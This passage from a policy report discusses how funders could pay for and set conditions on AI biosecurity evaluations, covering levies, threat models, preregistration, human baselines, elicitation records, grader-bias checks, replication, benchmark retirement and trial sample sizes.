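A levy could also pay for research that no single developer has enough reason to fund, such as an 860-person version of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. At $20 an hour, the participants' time alone would cost about $2.7 million. If five developers would each gain $1 million from the trial's information, none would pay for it alone, and each would rather a rival did. A levy of $540,000 each would cover that cost and leave every company better off.

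Someone still has to decide how to spend the money. If the companies sit on the board, they may favour tests that are cheap, quick and unlikely to delay a release. If a government department runs the fund, ministers can redirect it, as they did the British institute's remit. A board of scientists with fixed terms and no stake in any developer would be safer, although the field is so small that some board members would probably have friends at the companies.

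A levy also doesn't give evaluators access to models. Gujarat's regulator could send an auditor into a plant even if the owner objected to the choice. Without similar legal backing, a fund could assign and pay METR to evaluate a developer's models, but the developer could refuse it access. The EU's AI Office has such backing, but the Commission pays for its tests with public money. In the United States, the companies have promised to bring in outside auditors but still choose which ones.

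## Funding conditions that reward rigour

The conditions attached to funding can matter as much as whether it arrives as a grant, a prize or a contract. A levy on AI developers could pay for an 860-person laboratory trial, but the trial would still be bad if the team picked its main measure after seeing the results or failed to notice that the control group was using a chatbot. The US Air Force ran narrow and open competitions within one programme and got very different results by changing who chose the topic.

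Funders can set conditions on the threat model, the research plan, human baselines, private questions, elicitation, replication and the test's retirement. Nobody has measured whether any of these conditions improves AI evaluations. The evidence for them comes mostly from psychology and medicine, and it is much stronger for some than for others.

### A threat model and a threshold

A threat model describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and which abilities of an AI model would help them. The most detailed template is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000, trying to make a tightly regulated pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for such a group, so a test of how well a model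 troubleshoots experiments is relevant.

STREAM also has developers explain what a score would mean, preferably before they run the test. In one example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing. An applicant can write this explanation on one page, and a funder who reads it will know whether the test could affect a decision.

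The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, covering the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and tried to keep the work light, so a few sentences are enough for many criteria. Developers can withhold dangerous details if an independent body sees and vouches for them. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

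*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. Reporting also varied between tests in the same report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report met 5 of 19 for its best-documented test.

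Such omissions can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

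All three reports predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues, who helped write the standard, had the impression that reporting was improving. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A funder has more leverage over its grantees than a voluntary standard has over developers, because the funder can withhold the final payment until the report is complete.

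### Plans registered before the results

Researchers who register a study write down their hypotheses, measures, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the strictest version, the registered report. A journal reviews the plan and, if it is good enough, promises to publish the paper however the results turn out. The authors can add exploratory analyses later, but can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval. More than 300 journals offer the format.

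*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so journals were probably missing many studies that didn't support them. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But nobody assigned the papers to a format at random, and researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis and want a guarantee of publication. A low share of positive results also isn't a sign of quality, since a sloppy study with too few participants will usually find nothing.

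Parapsychology is an unusually good test of registration because most scientists think the effects it studies don't exist. *Registered reports* analyses 60 papers from the field. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in the registered ones. If none of the effects were real, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The plausible range for the registered papers, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes 5%, while the range for the ordinary papers starts at 21.5%.

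*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty. This evidence is preliminary, and the higher ratings for rigour may be because careful researchers prefer the format.

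Registration does little if nobody checks the finished paper against the plan. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites one study which found that only 13% of clinical trials reported outcomes that fully matched those registered. A funder should pay someone to make that comparison, which might take a day.

Some funders and journals have judged a single application for both money and publication, as *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine* explains. This would suit uplift trials, because a team could spend a year on one without worrying that a null result would be unpublishable. But publication is harder to promise when results may need to stay secret. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes a laboratory trial whose results go first to an independent board of biosafety and security experts, whose review determines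 whether and when they are released. That seems sensible for virology, and the board could still announce that the trial had finished, so that outsiders would know a result existed.

NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, recommends a lighter form of registration for automated tests. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to agree on their experiments and draft the report before they start setting up the model. Teams that get less than a week with an unreleased model would have good reason to do this anyway.

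### Human baselines

A human baseline can be cheap to fund. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how well experts perform as a group on the Virology Capabilities Test. A group is a tougher comparison for a model than one virologist working alone, and a more realistic one if the worry is an organised team.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. That comparison was also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

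Because mistakes like this are common, a funder should specify more than "include a baseline". *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 baselines and concludes that the methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models. The grant terms should cover who the participants are, how many there are, how long they get and whether they see the same questions as the model. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of nine experts has a standard error of 5 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between models.

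### Private questions and a record of elicitation

NAAIMES suggests keeping questions private so that they stay out of training data, although there is little evidence that this makes a benchmark last longer. The budget should cover a second team to look for errors, as it should for a secret government test. A sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out would give everyone else some idea of the test.

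The case for documenting elicitation is stronger. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025, cites research in which better prompts, tools and other techniques improved models as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

The institute's protocol is a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, decide on a type of analysis and run a pilot. They fix gross failures, such as a model that can't use its tools, and try the prompting techniques most likely to help. They also record what didn't work so colleagues don't repeat it. The institute also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, because a lone amateur won't build the software that a well-funded group might.

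An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. NAAIMES therefore suggests splitting a test into three: two to five questions to explore with, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. This uses up questions quickly. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

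*SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the evaluator saves only 25 of those questions for the final run, the standard error rises to 10 points. To bring it back to 5 with the same split, the test's author has to write 400 questions. NAAIMES treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large test can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

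### Checking the automated grader

Many tests now use a language model to mark long answers. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists some known biases in these graders, which tend to favour longer answers, certain styles, and models from their own family. Researchers usually check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, but an agreement rate doesn't separate random mistakes from consistent bias. Random mistakes only make a comparison between two models less precise, while a consistent bias can change which model scores higher.

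Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, separate them with a regression. People and the automated grader mark the same answers, and the researchers estimate what influences the marks. For marks out of ten, a simple version is

*score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)*

*φ = β₀ + β₁ · grader + β₂ · model + β₃ · (grader × model)*

*φ* is an underlying rating, and the cut-points *c* convert it into marks from 1 to 10. *Grader* is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for a person, and *model* is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. *β₁* measures whether the automated grader is generally harsher or more lenient than people, *β₂* whether A's answers are better than B's, and *β₃* whether the automated grader favours one model.

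Suppose people give both models an average of 6, while the grader gives A 7 and B 5. The grader's overall average matches the human one, so *β₁* is close to zero and the grader looks fine. But *β₃* is clearly positive, and a paper that relied on the grader would report a two-point lead for A that is absent from the human scores. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single number, which is useful when people have marked only a few answers.

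Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, including an example with 100 answers, so they show how to catch a biased grader but not how often real graders are biased. The check is affordable, since an expert who takes 15 minutes per answer can mark 100 in 25 hours. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool for testing graders, published by RAND.

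### Replication by another team

DARPA has paid for large-scale replication through SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social science described in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeats of the studies behind 274 published claims, mostly with samples large enough to find the original effect. The repeats produced a significant result in the same direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Thirteen ways of judging success gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Uplift trials are also experiments on people, so a funder has little reason to expect them to replicate much more often.

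*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that about a quarter of papers contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. It also cites a study in which journals that require data sharing published more reproducible results. The paper sets out four levels of openness for uplift trials: saying what was done, sharing the materials, having an outsider verify them, and repeating the work. It argues that researchers should make stronger claims only as they reach higher levels.

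A funder could likewise require every grantee to share what is safe to share, and pay for outside verification when a result might affect a model's release. A full repeat makes sense for very few laboratory trials, because it costs about as much as the original, but a second team can rerun a question set in an afternoon.

An uplift study can be replicated only if the model it tested is still available. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such studies. One was still planning a study when the model began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Before a trial starts, a funder should therefore ask for a promise from the developer to keep a frozen version available to evaluators.

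### A date for retiring the test

Benchmarks stay in use after they stop being useful because nobody has the job of withdrawing them. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says many biology tests are close to saturated. Developers often rely on such tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of the biorisk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

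A fixed date is easy to enforce but may come too early or too late. A score works better if the test's authors have said what scores mean. In the STREAM example, anything under 60% is reassuring. Once frontier models pass 60%, the test can't provide reassurance about them, and its authors should say so publicly and start work on a replacement. They could keep using it on smaller models that still score below 60%.

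The grantee should also run the old and new versions on the same few models, so that readers can connect the two sets of scores. The funder has to hold back some of the grant for this, perhaps 15%, and the team has to stay together long enough to spend it. No study has compared tests with and without retirement rules, so the argument for these rules rests on how quickly past benchmarks stopped being useful.

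### Hewlett pays for validation

A funder can pay for validation directly instead of adding it to a benchmark grant. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to a team led by Stephen Turner at the University of Virginia to find out how well benchmark scores predict what a person can do with a model. Good Ventures gave Dawn Song's team almost exactly the same amount to build one hacking benchmark.

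UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a plan to recruit about 150 senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students in fields such as biology. The team will randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a frontier model or a web search. The contractor Signature Science will score each protocol and then try to carry it out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote it. All the organisms are harmless. The grant also pays for research on removing risky knowledge from models.

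Each protocol will therefore have both a score on paper and a result from the laboratory, so the team can see how often the paper score was right. If the two agree closely, later evaluators could skip much of the laboratory work. The trial won't show whether a beginner could carry out the protocols, because professionals will do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested those hands-on skills, so the two designs complement each other.

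If everyone in the AI group uses the same model, the trial will compare one set of benchmark scores with one measure of real help, which is too little to show how the two rise together. Testing three models of different strengths would be more informative, but would leave only about 37 students in each of the four groups.

### What a budget can detect

Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with web search, and a funder wants an 80% chance of noticing if a model raises that to 20%. The number of people needed in each group is

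*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p₁* = 0.1 and *p₂* = 0.2, *n* is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 people per group, so the trial needs 392 people in total.

Kelly and colleagues want a limit of 0.5% for new causal claims, which replaces 1.96 with 2.81 and raises the cost considerably.

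| Rise in success | People per group, 5% limit | People per group, 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | about 730 |
| 10% to 20% | about 196 | about 333 |
| 10% to 30% | about 59 | about 100 |

The stricter limit reduces false alarms, but in a trial of fixed size it also makes a real danger easier to miss. A funder that worries more about missed dangers than false alarms might reasonably keep the 5% limit and spend the savings on replication.

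Most trials are far too small by either standard. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, with 55 people in each group, has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

Suppose the funder has $4 million, each participant costs $10,000, and the true difference between groups is 10 points. One trial with 400 people has about an 81% chance of detecting that difference. Ten trials with 40 people each have roughly a 14% chance apiece, so there is nearly an 80% chance that at least one will detect it. But with 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 22 points to count as significant. If only the successful teams publish, their results will make the model look more than twice as helpful as it is.

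The ten teams could recover most of the lost precision by using the same tasks, measures and model version and pooling their results. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want shared task libraries for similar reasons. But the funder would then, in effect, be running one large trial in ten places and paying for ten laboratories and ten ethics reviews.

Small grants are much better for finding new ideas. If each of 40 grants of $100,000 has a 5% chance of producing a useful new method, the chance of at least one success is 87%. Four grants of $1 million would each need a 40% chance of success to match that. A single big trial also covers only one pathway to harm, and one interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others. A funder could use small grants to choose and pilot the tasks, then put most of its trial money into one or two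 large studies.

### Keeping up with new models

By the time a team has registered its plan, recruited 400 people and found someone to replicate the work, developers may have released two more generations of models. If a reviewer then asks about a newer model, the team needs a new group of participants. STREAM's 28 criteria and Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines also add up to 61 items of paperwork, which RAND can handle more easily than a new non-profit with three staff. Heavy conditions could therefore direct even more money to organisations that are already well funded. NAAIMES says it is still an open question which steps an evaluator short of money should put first.

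Much of the work can happen before the model exists. A plan can give a rule for choosing a model instead of naming one, such as taking the highest-scoring model, on the day recruitment ends, that a developer will freeze for eight weeks. The funder can have its own reviewers approve the plan in two weeks instead of waiting for a journal. It can also match the conditions to the stakes. A $50,000 question set needs a threat model, a sample question and a retirement rule, which fit on two pages. The expensive conditions should apply when someone intends to cite the result as evidence that a model is safe. The funder should pay for these as separate budget items, or grantees will cut them first.

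Fast results are also less useful than they seem if they are wrong. OpenAI had its virology result in time for o3's release, but that result hid a nine-point improvement.

The objection still holds for questions that need an answer within weeks. No funding condition will make a 400-person trial finish before a release date, so evaluators will have to rely on question sets, agent tasks and red-teaming. An occasional large trial can help them interpret those scores, but only while new models help people in roughly the same way as the model in the trial did.
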